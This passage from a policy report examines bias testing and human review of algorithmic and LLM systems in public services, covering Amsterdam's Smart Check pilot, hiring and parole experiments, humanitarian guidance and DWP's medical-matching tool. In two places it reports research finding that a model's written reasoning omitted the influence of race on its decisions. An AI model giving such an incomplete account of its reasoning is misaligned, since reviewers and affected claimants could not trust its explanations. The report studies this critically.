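Some groups are too small for a statistical test to detect discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a way to calculate how extreme a group's results must be before they count as evidence. For example, if the council refuses half of all applicants, it would refuse everyone in a group of four about 6% of the time by chance (0.5⁴). That result would not be significant at the 5% level, even though nobody in the group received money.

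The choice of statistical test also affects whether a gap is detected. In simulations of 500 people for *FairTree* (2026), one method reliably found a gap even when the smaller group made up only 20% of the sample, while another had little power to detect one at any group size. For very small groups, the council can read every refusal. It can also create any number of matched files, regardless of how many real applicants belong to the group.

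### Biased measuring tools

An agency that tests summaries or letters needs a tool to score the text, and that tool can itself be biased. Before relying on it, the agency should check, as Rickman did, that changing only the gender in a text doesn't change the score.

Many researchers now use another LLM to judge a model's answers for bias. Staab and colleagues found that these judges could mistake a response that discussed a stereotype for one that expressed it, and that random differences between answers could look like bias. Their judge therefore compared three answers for each identity and scored whether the model had acknowledged the bias and whether the difference was relevant to the question. They checked the judge's scores against the opinions of 47 people.

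They also found differences that counting positive and negative words might miss. The researchers told Qwen3 that a teacher had asked a parent to repeat themselves, and asked it for a script for future meetings. The script for a white parent included an offer to rephrase or slow down, while the one for a Hispanic parent was written as if the parent needed help to communicate and suggested an interpreter.

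Mistakes in a tool can also depend on language. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 43,200 model answers in 12 languages to claims about work, such as whether men or women make better managers. The scoring software recorded some disagreement in Russian, Arabic, Bengali and French as neutral, which affected 4.92% of all answers. This made the models' preferences look weaker until the researchers corrected it. A council that tested letters only in English would miss this kind of fault.

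Guey and colleagues also tested the models on every claim and its opposite. When the models rejected a claim, they did so more strongly than they endorsed its opposite, so testing only one version would have been misleading.

The answers that an agency treats as correct when it tests a system can be biased as well. Weerts describes a commercial system in the United States that used the cost of people's past care to estimate how much care they needed. Less money had gone to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so the system underestimated their needs. It would have looked accurate to an auditor who checked it against the same spending data.

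### Missing data and deleted characteristics

Agencies often don't know which groups their claimants belong to. Dutch organisations usually have data on sex and age, so they often test for those, but privacy law makes it much harder to use data on migration background or sexual orientation. Weerts reports that an organisation can wait years to learn whether it may use data it already holds. Asking people to volunteer this information helps only if those who agree are similar to those who don't.

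Matched tests avoid part of this problem, because the tester chooses the identity in each file. They can't show how real decisions affect different groups, so an agency still needs some data on its claimants. Another body, such as a national statistics office, may be able to link the records and return only totals to the agency.

Testing is still necessary after an agency deletes race or nationality from the input. Young and Matthews cite research on nine open-weight models in which the wording of CVs still revealed people's identities after researchers had removed the obvious details. An agency can check for remaining clues by testing whether a model can predict the deleted characteristic from the edited files better than chance. If the agency has also deleted the characteristic from its own records, checking whether the system discriminates will be much harder.

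Removing information about a person's race and gender can change a model's decision. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared decisions with and without this information. For GPT-4.1, the average change was 3.85 logits, enough to move a 50% chance of "yes" to 98% or 2%, although an answer that was already nearly certain would change much less. Some of the change may come from the different wording, but the answers were also systematically more positive for some groups. The experiment did not test indirect clues such as dialect.

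### Testing again after changes

Test results apply only to the configuration tested. Young and Matthews recommend testing each configuration that an organisation uses, because turning on written reasoning or storing the weights less precisely can change a model's answers. A council should therefore rerun its matched files when its supplier updates the model or a manager rewrites the prompt. It also needs new files from time to time, because old decisions can become a poor guide when the law changes.

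Testing before launch can't replace checks on live decisions. Weerts told Cursor, the Eindhoven university magazine, that discrimination can only really be established once it has happened (*Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*).

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did most of what this procedure requires, but its system, Smart Check, still failed. Smart Check was a scoring model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the case, based on a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*.

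When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. Investigations may delay payments, and more than half of them find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the real errors and treat groups more fairly.

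The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects the score.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version:

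| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the system was biased even though nationality had been deleted. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

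The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few agencies do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. For applications that had not deserved it, they did the reverse. This nearly closed the gap on the city's chosen measure, but the two groups came to differ more in the share of their flags that were wrong, and the model became less fair to full-time parents. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, although reweighting did not do so in Amsterdam. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it argues that reducing one kind of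 bias always increases another.

A council of benefit recipients and their representatives had already objected in March 2022, saying that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop, and that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables in response but continued. Before the pilot, it wrote in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* that the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

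According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the live pilot ran between April and August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. An employee checked each flag before any full investigation, and another made the final decision. This time, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

It isn't clear why the bias reversed. The pilot may have been too small to measure it reliably. Suppose there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, and chance could easily produce that gap. The city would need about 3,200 people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

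The city's evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and made fewer false accusations, but the journalists found that it led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved one. The two methods were hard to compare directly because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot. The threshold for a flag was probably also too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

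The city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city's own bias analysis was inconclusive, and the project manager said the team could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. The team wanted another 12 months of testing, but Groot Wassink thought it would be hard to justify a system that might prove heavily biased. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

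Smart Check was trained on the city's own cases and used only 15 facts, so it isn't evidence of how biased LLMs are. But the problems with its testing could easily affect an LLM. A correction for one group can harm another, and a system that passes its tests can behave differently with new applicants. An agency with a commercial LLM would also have fewer ways to respond, because it can't reweight the supplier's training data. If the LLM writes summaries, the agency can't test it simply by counting right and wrong flags.

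An agency considering an LLM could first test its caseworkers for bias, as Amsterdam did, to see whether the model was likely to make decisions fairer or less fair. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. By June 2025, the city had postponed a promised report on caseworkers' biases several times.

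## Whether human reviewers correct biased outputs

Amsterdam had an employee check Smart Check's flags, and agencies that use generative models also rely on human review. Nevada's referees must approve every draft ruling, and the EU's AI Act treats human oversight as a way to protect people's rights. But reviewers can correct only the biased outputs they notice, and they see one file at a time. If a model leaves a diagnosis out of 8% of women's summaries and 4% of men's, each omission looks like an ordinary mistake, and an official who reads 20 files a week may never see the pattern.

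The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes 12 mistaken assumptions about human oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Two are about the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven are about how people and systems interact:

- Automation does not influence human judgement.
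- A decision is not automated if a person supervises it.
- The person has the authority to disagree.
- The person has the practical means to override the system.
- People and machines work better together.
- Explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a faulty system.

The other three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and want to protect the people affected.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to lose accuracy on decisions and to do better at creating content. It outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was the more accurate of the two. Human review is therefore most promising where staff are better at the work than the model.

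### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. A caseworker might approve a summary because it reads well, without opening the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels that supposedly came from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Both novices and experts were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

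Selective adherence means following a machine's suggestion mainly when it agrees with one's own prior view or prejudice. A caseworker who distrusts young single mothers might accept a harsh recommendation about one of them but question the same recommendation about a married father. This can widen the gap between two groups even if the review removes many errors, as this invented example shows:

| | Married fathers | Single mothers |
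|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model wrongly recommends refusal | 40 | 60 |
| Share of these that reviewers correct | 60% | 30% |
| Still wrongly refused | 16 | 42 |

The model makes 1.5 times as many mistakes about single mothers as about fathers, and after human review single mothers receive 2.6 times as many wrongful refusals. Correcting the same share of mistakes in each group would reduce the number of people harmed but leave the ratio unchanged. If the reviewers had corrected half, 20 fathers and 30 mothers would have been wrongly refused, which is still a ratio of 1.5.

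### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The largest of these experiments on discrimination comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. As a proxy for performance at work, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much of the money to pay back.

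The researchers then trained four random forests, scoring models that combine the results of many decision trees, to predict how applicants would do. Each of the two tasks had a "generic" model, which used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and a "fair" model, which left out gender and nationality. The advice in this experiment therefore came from scoring models, not a generative model.

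Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair system and 477 had advice from the generic one, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair system that relying on it would not. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so users of the generic system could see that it lowered applicants' grades for being women.

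The professionals relied little on either system. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. They followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, despite the warning.

This weak influence still changed which applicants did well. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. The professionals also favoured Germans when they decided alone, and the fair system did not correct that.

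The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer, and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system. In a benefits office, a reviewer with the same attitude might approve a doubtful refusal because managers want to reduce spending.

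### An experiment with simulated hiring advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much stronger reliance. Their University of Washington study asked 528 people recruited online to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to construction manager. In each round, participants saw CVs from two white men, two men from one other racial group, and a fifth candidate whose CV the researchers had written for a different job. They had four minutes to pick three people to interview. A separate group of people had confirmed that the four suitable CVs were about equally good.

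Each participant completed one round without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations. In one of the AI rounds, the recommendations favoured neither group. In the other two, they favoured the same group, once moderately and once completely. The researchers based the moderate level on the racial bias of three real language models that had ranked CVs. Participants did not know that the experiment was about bias.

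For well-paid jobs, the results were:

| Simulated recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only other candidates | 0% | 9% |

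Participants treated the groups equally without biased advice, but when the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced the bias almost exactly. They resisted only when the bias was total, and then only slightly. Distrusting the AI did not reliably prevent this influence. When the AI recommended only candidates who weren't white for well-paid jobs, participants who called the recommendations poor were still 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than without AI.

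An implicit association test, a timed sorting task about race and status, seemed to help when participants took it before choosing candidates. They made less stereotypical choices than participants who took it afterwards. For example, their preference for Black candidates for well-paid jobs was 13 percentage points higher. Some employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias.

The evidence for this effect is limited, because the overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the comparisons between individual groups was. Taking the test also appeared to move choices away from stereotypes regardless of the direction of the AI's bias. If a model already favoured Black candidates for a well-paid job, the same shift would add to that bias. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices, so an agency could not use the scores to pick fair reviewers.

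The researchers discarded the 15% of rounds in which participants chose the unsuitable candidate, because that choice suggested they weren't paying attention. An agency can't discard the decisions of its inattentive reviewers, so performance in a real office could be worse.

### Why the two results differ

The gap between 55% and 90% arises partly because the researchers measured different things. In the Washington experiment, anyone who picked three suitable candidates had to favour one group by two to one. The candidates were also equally good, so participants could use the AI to break a tie without choosing a weaker candidate. The European professionals had stated their own preferences beforehand and compared people who differed in age, education, income and interview score, so they had more reasons to disagree with the advice.

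Biased advice can lead to unfair outcomes even when reviewers rely on it little. In the European experiment, the advice changed few individual choices, but it shifted them in the same direction across thousands of pairs. This reversed the average preference between men and women.

Other differences may have mattered too. Most of the Washington participants had little or no hiring experience, and they worked under a strict time limit with no warning about bias. The warning alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the European professionals relied just as little on the system they had been told was fair. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

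Automation bias fits the Washington results well. Gaudeul and colleagues explain their results by the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice because it comes from a machine. They also conclude that the professionals followed the discriminatory system more when its recommendations matched their preferences, which would be selective adherence. Their analysis supports this only weakly, because the professionals' preferences affected their choices about as much with either system as without AI. Someone who prefers men will often agree with a system that favours men, even if the system doesn't influence them.

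The Washington results don't fit selective adherence well either. Neither participants' stated beliefs about race nor their association test scores helped to predict how they responded to the AI. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 percentage points on average when the AI completely followed racial stereotypes, but by 49 points when it completely contradicted those stereotypes. They may have resisted the stereotypical bias because they recognised it, and missed the opposite bias because it was unfamiliar.

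Evidence from public officials gives more support to selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, who found that frontline officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. The housing experiment with 458 online participants is also consistent with selective adherence, because risk estimates strengthened some participants' existing decision styles.

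The rate at which reviewers agree with a model is a poor measure of whether they correct its biased outputs. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that people in one laboratory study changed 7% of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice, while judges in another study followed recommendations 70% of the time. These figures may be compatible, since judges would often have made the same decision without the recommendation. If an agency's staff accept 95% of a model's drafts, the agency can't tell from that rate whether the staff are careless or the drafts are good.

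### A field study of recruiters

Human involvement made outcomes fairer at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) examined 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs, and the recruiter could consider or skip the recommendations before searching the database.

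Kaya and Bogers compared how often suitably qualified women and men appeared on candidate lists. The software's recommendations were less balanced than the lists that recruiters made by hand. The most balanced lists came from recruiters who considered the recommendations and then searched for more people themselves. Lists also became fairer as recruiters deliberated more.

However, the portal hid candidates' names, photographs, ages and genders, so the recruiters had little chance to favour men or women directly, whereas a social worker reading a care record can't avoid learning the person's gender. The recruiters also chose when to use the recommendations, often according to how hard the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies may explain part of the difference. The software matched CVs to jobs and did not generate text.

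### Child-welfare case notes

Reviewers of case notes face a harder problem, because they may disagree about the right answer. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that was concerned about staying involved with some families for too long. When a family needs continuing support, the agency writes a plan with specific activities, such as finding a mediator for separated parents. The researchers used a small version of Llama 3.1 to identify whether each later case note showed work on these activities.

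One researcher read all 6,031 notes from 100 cases and labelled them by hand, consulting two colleagues from the agency about the unclear ones. The model's answers matched the manual labels less well in longer cases:

| Length of case | Same answer | Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) | Irrelevant notes labelled relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
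| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

The longest cases often involved new problems that the plan didn't cover, such as a parent's arrest. The model tended to label notes about these problems as relevant to the plan. A manager who saw only the labels might believe that a family was working through its plan when it was actually dealing with a crisis. The model also missed the significance of hospital acronyms and specialist terms that a local caseworker would know.

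Some disagreements had no clear right answer. In one case, the parents were supposed to work with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating. Managers might not count the mediation as progress because it was outside the caseworker's job, while a colleague might see it as essential. A reviewer needs social-work training to judge such a note, and two trained reviewers could still disagree.

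Moon and colleagues did not test whether caseworkers would correct the labels, or whether errors were more common for some groups of families. They describe earlier research in which child-welfare workers recognised and overrode mistaken recommendations from risk-scoring tools. Some workers also manipulated the information they entered into a tool. An agency that counts overrides would miss this, because the tool's output would appear to match the worker's decision.

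### Unemployment claims in Colorado

The Colorado trial by Magesh and colleagues had more encouraging results for trained staff working with generated text. Its eight officials produced 788 sets of follow-up questions. When they had a draft from the model, they used it unedited 22% of the time, discarded almost all of it only 1% of the time, and edited it in the other cases.

The editing improved the questions. In 202 blind comparisons, quality reviewers strongly preferred the versions officials produced with the model to those the model wrote alone. The researchers found little evidence of automation bias or algorithm aversion.

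This shows that officials can improve a model's drafts, but not how many mistakes they catch. The researchers did not plant errors in the drafts, and the 22% that officials left unchanged may have been good already. They also did not report whether the editing corrected differences in how the model treated men and women or speakers of different languages.

The task may have helped, because an official who writes questions for a claimant has to think about what is missing from the file, while one who approves a finished ruling can agree without doing so. This explanation would fit the review of 106 experiments, in which people and AI did better together when creating content than when making decisions. The draft still influenced the result. When officials followed up on a claim, they asked an average of 4.3 questions with the model and 3.8 without it.

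A reviewer's usefulness also depends on the quality of the model's advice. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

### Warnings, explanations and opposing arguments

The European experiment showed that a warning about discrimination may not be enough. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried a more specific warning. They asked 48 people without relevant expertise to grant or refuse parole to offenders. They assigned the same criminal histories to Black and white men and women, so differences in the histories could not explain differences in the decisions.

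Participants made decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. With the chart, their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. But adding the chart to the recommendations made only a marginal difference. The recommendations were deliberately balanced and the researchers had generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment doesn't show that a chart would help reviewers correct a system that really discriminates.

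Explanations of individual recommendations can make reviewers less accurate. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, and chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. LLMs readily produce such explanations, and Karvonen and Marks found that a model's written reasoning could omit the influence of race entirely.

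Showing reviewers both sides of an argument has had better results. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall, which suggests they became less accurate when it was right. An agency could ask a model to argue both for and against an award, but the experiment used factual questions and did not measure discrimination.

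### What review needs in order to work

Reviewers can correct only the outputs they see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper about AI in public services, makes this point but does not test how well reviewers perform. If a model sorts letters and staff check only those marked "urgent", they will miss a desperate letter marked "routine".

Making a judgement before seeing the output should help a reviewer avoid being led by it. An asylum official could read the transcript and note the main facts before opening the summary. Recchia and colleagues mention delaying the output as a proposed remedy but did not test it. The other experiments did not test it either, because participants who first decided without AI then moved on to different cases. The method also uses some of the time the model was supposed to save. At Jobindex, seeing the recommendations first was associated with fairer lists, so the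 best order may depend on the task.

A reviewer also needs the source file, because a summary doesn't show what it omits. But the evidence suggests that access to the file isn't enough. The Washington participants could see every CV and still copied the AI's bias. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Reviewers may search a file mainly for facts that support the summary, so it might be better to ask them to look for important facts that it leaves out.

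Researchers have tested the effect of review time only indirectly. People corrected fewer labels when correcting them took effort, and Danish recruiters produced fairer lists when they deliberated more, but no experiment reviewed here gave reviewers different amounts of time with the same biased outputs. Workload targets can also lead reviewers to skip checks they are formally required to make. The EDPS reports that many employees working on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, approved notices without proper review because management wanted volume.

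The case for giving reviewers authority to override outputs rests mainly on failures in real services. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Authority alone doesn't make decisions fair. The European professionals were free to reject any recommendation, but they rejected fair advice as often as discriminatory advice.

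Reviewers could learn from feedback on outcomes which of their decisions were wrong. The European participants complained that they had no such feedback, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test whether this helps. In a benefits office, the data should come from reassessing a random sample of decisions, because many wrongful refusals are never appealed.

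An agency can check its reviewers by planting test cases, which are files with a known mistake, among the real ones. For example, it could remove a recent fall from a summary and see whether the reviewer restores it. Experiments such as the one with radiologists use the same idea to measure how often people accept wrong advice. None of the research described here tests whether regularly planting test cases keeps reviewers alert, so using them as a lasting safeguard is still only a recommendation.

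The number of planted cases limits what an agency can conclude from a test. Reviewers who miss 10% of mistakes still have about a 4% chance of catching all 30 planted ones (0.9³⁰). A perfect score on 30 cases is therefore reasonable evidence that reviewers miss fewer than about one in ten, but it can't show that they miss fewer than one in a hundred.

To test whether reviewers discriminate, the agency would plant the same mistake in matched files, such as a man's and a woman's, and randomly assign them to different reviewers. If the mistake was an omitted fall, and reviewers restored it in 45 of 50 men's summaries but only 30 of 50 women's, the difference would be too large to plausibly blame on chance. The agency would then know that human review was adding to the discrimination, even if each decision looked reasonable on its own.

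## What organisations do to supervise these systems

Tests that use matched files or planted mistakes protect claimants only if someone runs them, keeps the records they depend on and can act on the results. An organisation has to arrange this through decisions that start before it has a system and end when it stops using one.

### From approval to stopping

**Whether to use a model.** In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch complain that too many American officials go straight to how to introduce AI without asking whether to use it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has at least once chosen a simpler tool. It considered LLMs for flagging claimants' urgent messages but does not currently use them for this, according to its *Urgent Journal Messages*.

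One form of supervision is to bar AI from certain tasks. The main rule at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions is that it does not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying a payment, as the minister Andrew Western told MPs (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025). This rules out automatic refusals, but an official could still refuse a payment because of a slanted AI summary. *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a set of tools for aid agencies, suggests more specific bans, for example on contact with children or on processing information that identifies people.

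McElhinney and colleagues want a named senior person to be accountable for each system. DWP's public records give a job title, not a name. For its medical-matching tool, the approver is a deputy director of the Cross Boundary Team, which also contains the unit that built the tool. Someone in that position knows the system well but may be slow to find fault with it.

Nevada's contract with Google set an accuracy standard. McElhinney and colleagues recommend that agencies also ask suppliers for documentation of the training data and known weaknesses, notice of model updates, a right to audit, and a way to take their data with them when they leave. They accept that suppliers of large commercial models rarely give access to training data, so an agency using such a model has to rely mostly on its own tests.

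A useful log records the model version, the output and any change the reviewer made, so staff can trace a complaint to its cause. However, logs of claimants' words can expose private information. To test the medical-matching tool, DWP spent only a few hours recording what people typed, then reduced the logging again. This protected claimants' privacy but left the department with little data for testing.

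Amsterdam compared wrongful flags by sex and nationality and published the results. Evaluations can easily omit such comparisons. DWP gave more than 3,500 staff Microsoft's generative assistant, Copilot, and focused its evaluation on time saved, job satisfaction and the quality of work. These measures suit an office assistant, but they would not show whether Copilot affected some claimants more than others.

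**Informing beneficiaries and responding to feedback.** People who apply online for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for those whose illness or disability limits their work, see a privacy notice on the first screen. It directs them to a general charter that mentions AI. The Department for Work and Pensions has also stopped routinely putting Universal Credit claims on hold when its fraud model flags them. It made the change after "feedback from claimants and elected representatives", according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. Wrong flags now do less harm, although the change doesn't make the model's flagging any fairer.

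Amsterdam ended its Smart Check pilot because it could not be sure that the system wasn't discriminating. McElhinney and colleagues list events that should prompt a new assessment, including a supplier's update, accuracy falling below an agreed level, and frontline staff starting to ignore the output. Staff should log a suspected incident without waiting for proof. For riskier systems, they should tell the person responsible within 24 hours, and that person should protect anyone affected before investigating. It helps to agree before launch what will trigger a reassessment or a stop, because a team that has spent two years on a system will find it harder to admit that it should stop.

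### Humanitarian guidance in 2026

Three sets of guidance for aid agencies came out in the spring of 2026. The most detailed is SAFE AI, whose tools the charity CDAC Network published in May with British government funding. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy published two short guides that month, *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector* and *Ethical AI use and decision-making in humanitarian work*. Nutrition Cluster's *AI Bias* (2026) collects notes from a discussion among people who work on nutrition in emergencies. It does not represent the official views of the Global Nutrition Cluster, which coordinates that work.

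| | SAFE AI tools | Leadership Academy guides | Nutrition Cluster notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Depends on risk; an expert must decide in the riskiest uses | Reviewers need the right knowledge and authority, and overriding should be easy | People should oversee AI, which should not replace them |
| Bias | Compare results by group, usually every quarter for riskier uses, with a yearly independent audit | Ask which communities the data miss | Put outputs through normal clearance or team leaders |
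| Telling people | Notify communities before launch, in their own languages | Give people a way to question decisions | Report which tools were used and how |
| Stopping | Triggers, incident steps and a plan for closing the system | Stop and report if an output causes harm | No procedure |
| Main gap | No numerical limits on unfairness | No standard for how well reviewers must perform | Little on decisions about individuals |

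SAFE AI sorts uses of AI into three tiers. Tier 1 covers internal uses that are easy to reverse and need no data about beneficiaries. Tier 2 covers uses where a model influences decisions, such as whom to help first, under human oversight. Tier 3 covers uses that directly affect access to aid, protection or accurate information. A tool that summarises case files would be at least Tier 2, because it needs beneficiaries' data.

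The requirements become much stricter with each tier. In Tier 3, affected communities must help design the system and be able to require it to pause or stop. If an agency can't arrange this, it should not go ahead. An agency must also abandon any project that could exclude a group from help in ways the agency couldn't detect and correct. McElhinney and colleagues count a documented decision not to use AI as a success, which might make it easier for staff to recommend against using it.

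Each agency sets its own limits when using the tools. One charity could accept a two-point gap in approval rates between men and women and another a ten-point gap, and both could claim to follow SAFE AI. The Tier 1 advice is also contradictory. Human oversight is "recommended but not mandatory" in one passage, but another tells agencies to have a person review every output before anyone acts on it.

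To counter automation bias in Tier 1, McElhinney and colleagues suggest asking the model for its reasoning. This remedy is weak because the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks showed that a model's reasoning can leave out the influence of race. A more promising suggestion, for Tier 3, is to require staff to complete a manual step before using an output and to briefly justify their decision whether they accept or override it. Most guidance requires reasons only when staff disagree with the model, which makes agreeing easier.

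The Humanitarian Leadership Academy sensibly advises agencies to decide in advance where a person must check the output, record every override and name someone accountable for each decision. But it doesn't specify how many mistakes a reviewer should catch or how long a check should take, so it is hard to measure how well the review works. The Academy also claims that checking a finding always takes less time than is lost by acting on a flawed one. That can't always be true, because most checks find nothing wrong and some mistakes are trivial. A team with 200 summaries and one afternoon to review them needs to know which ones to check first.

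The companion guide on ethics is more useful on gaps in the data. For example, mobile phone data may underrepresent women and older people, and official records may omit people who never registered. The guide advises agencies to keep a way for people to get help without AI, and to record how they resolved any conflict between the model's output and what the community told them.

The Nutrition Cluster's notes are mostly about images. They cite a Bloomberg test in which women made up 7% of an image generator's pictures of doctors, although 39% of American doctors are women. Their main remedy, clearance by team leaders, comes from a 2023 guide by the Digital Humanitarian Network. A manager can spot a demeaning photograph before it goes on a poster, but clearance would work less well for case summaries, where bias rarely shows in a single file.

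There is little evidence that agencies follow any of this guidance. SAFE AI asks them to record their decisions on a "Transparency Card" and to publish parts of it, but leaves a shared collection of cards for a later phase. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy reports that 75% of humanitarian workers use AI regularly, while fewer than a quarter of organisations have a formal policy. Members of the Nutrition Cluster group thought that writers should declare when AI had helped them, but that the sector didn't seem to be doing so.

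### Matching medical conditions at the Department for Work and Pensions

DWP serves around 23 million people in Great Britain and has published more about its systems than most benefits agencies. Its best-documented language model is the medical-matching tool. People who claim ESA online describe their condition in their own words, and the tool finds the closest entry on an official list. Software registers the claim with that entry, and an official then reviews the case and decides whether to pay.

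From July 2020, the tool used "fuzzy matching", which compares spellings. According to DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* (2025), it found the right condition only 35% of the time. DWP replaced it with a language model in 2024. Slides by Anderton, who leads delivery for the unit that built the tool, compare the two versions:

| What the claimant wrote | Spelling-based match | Language model's match |
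|---|---|---|
| Chronic fatigue | Chronic renal failure | Fatigue |
| Complex PTSD | Coma | Post-traumatic stress disorder |
| Torn rotator cuff (repair) | Termination of pregnancy | Rotator cuff injury or syndrome |
| Severe asthma | Severe hypertension | Asthma |
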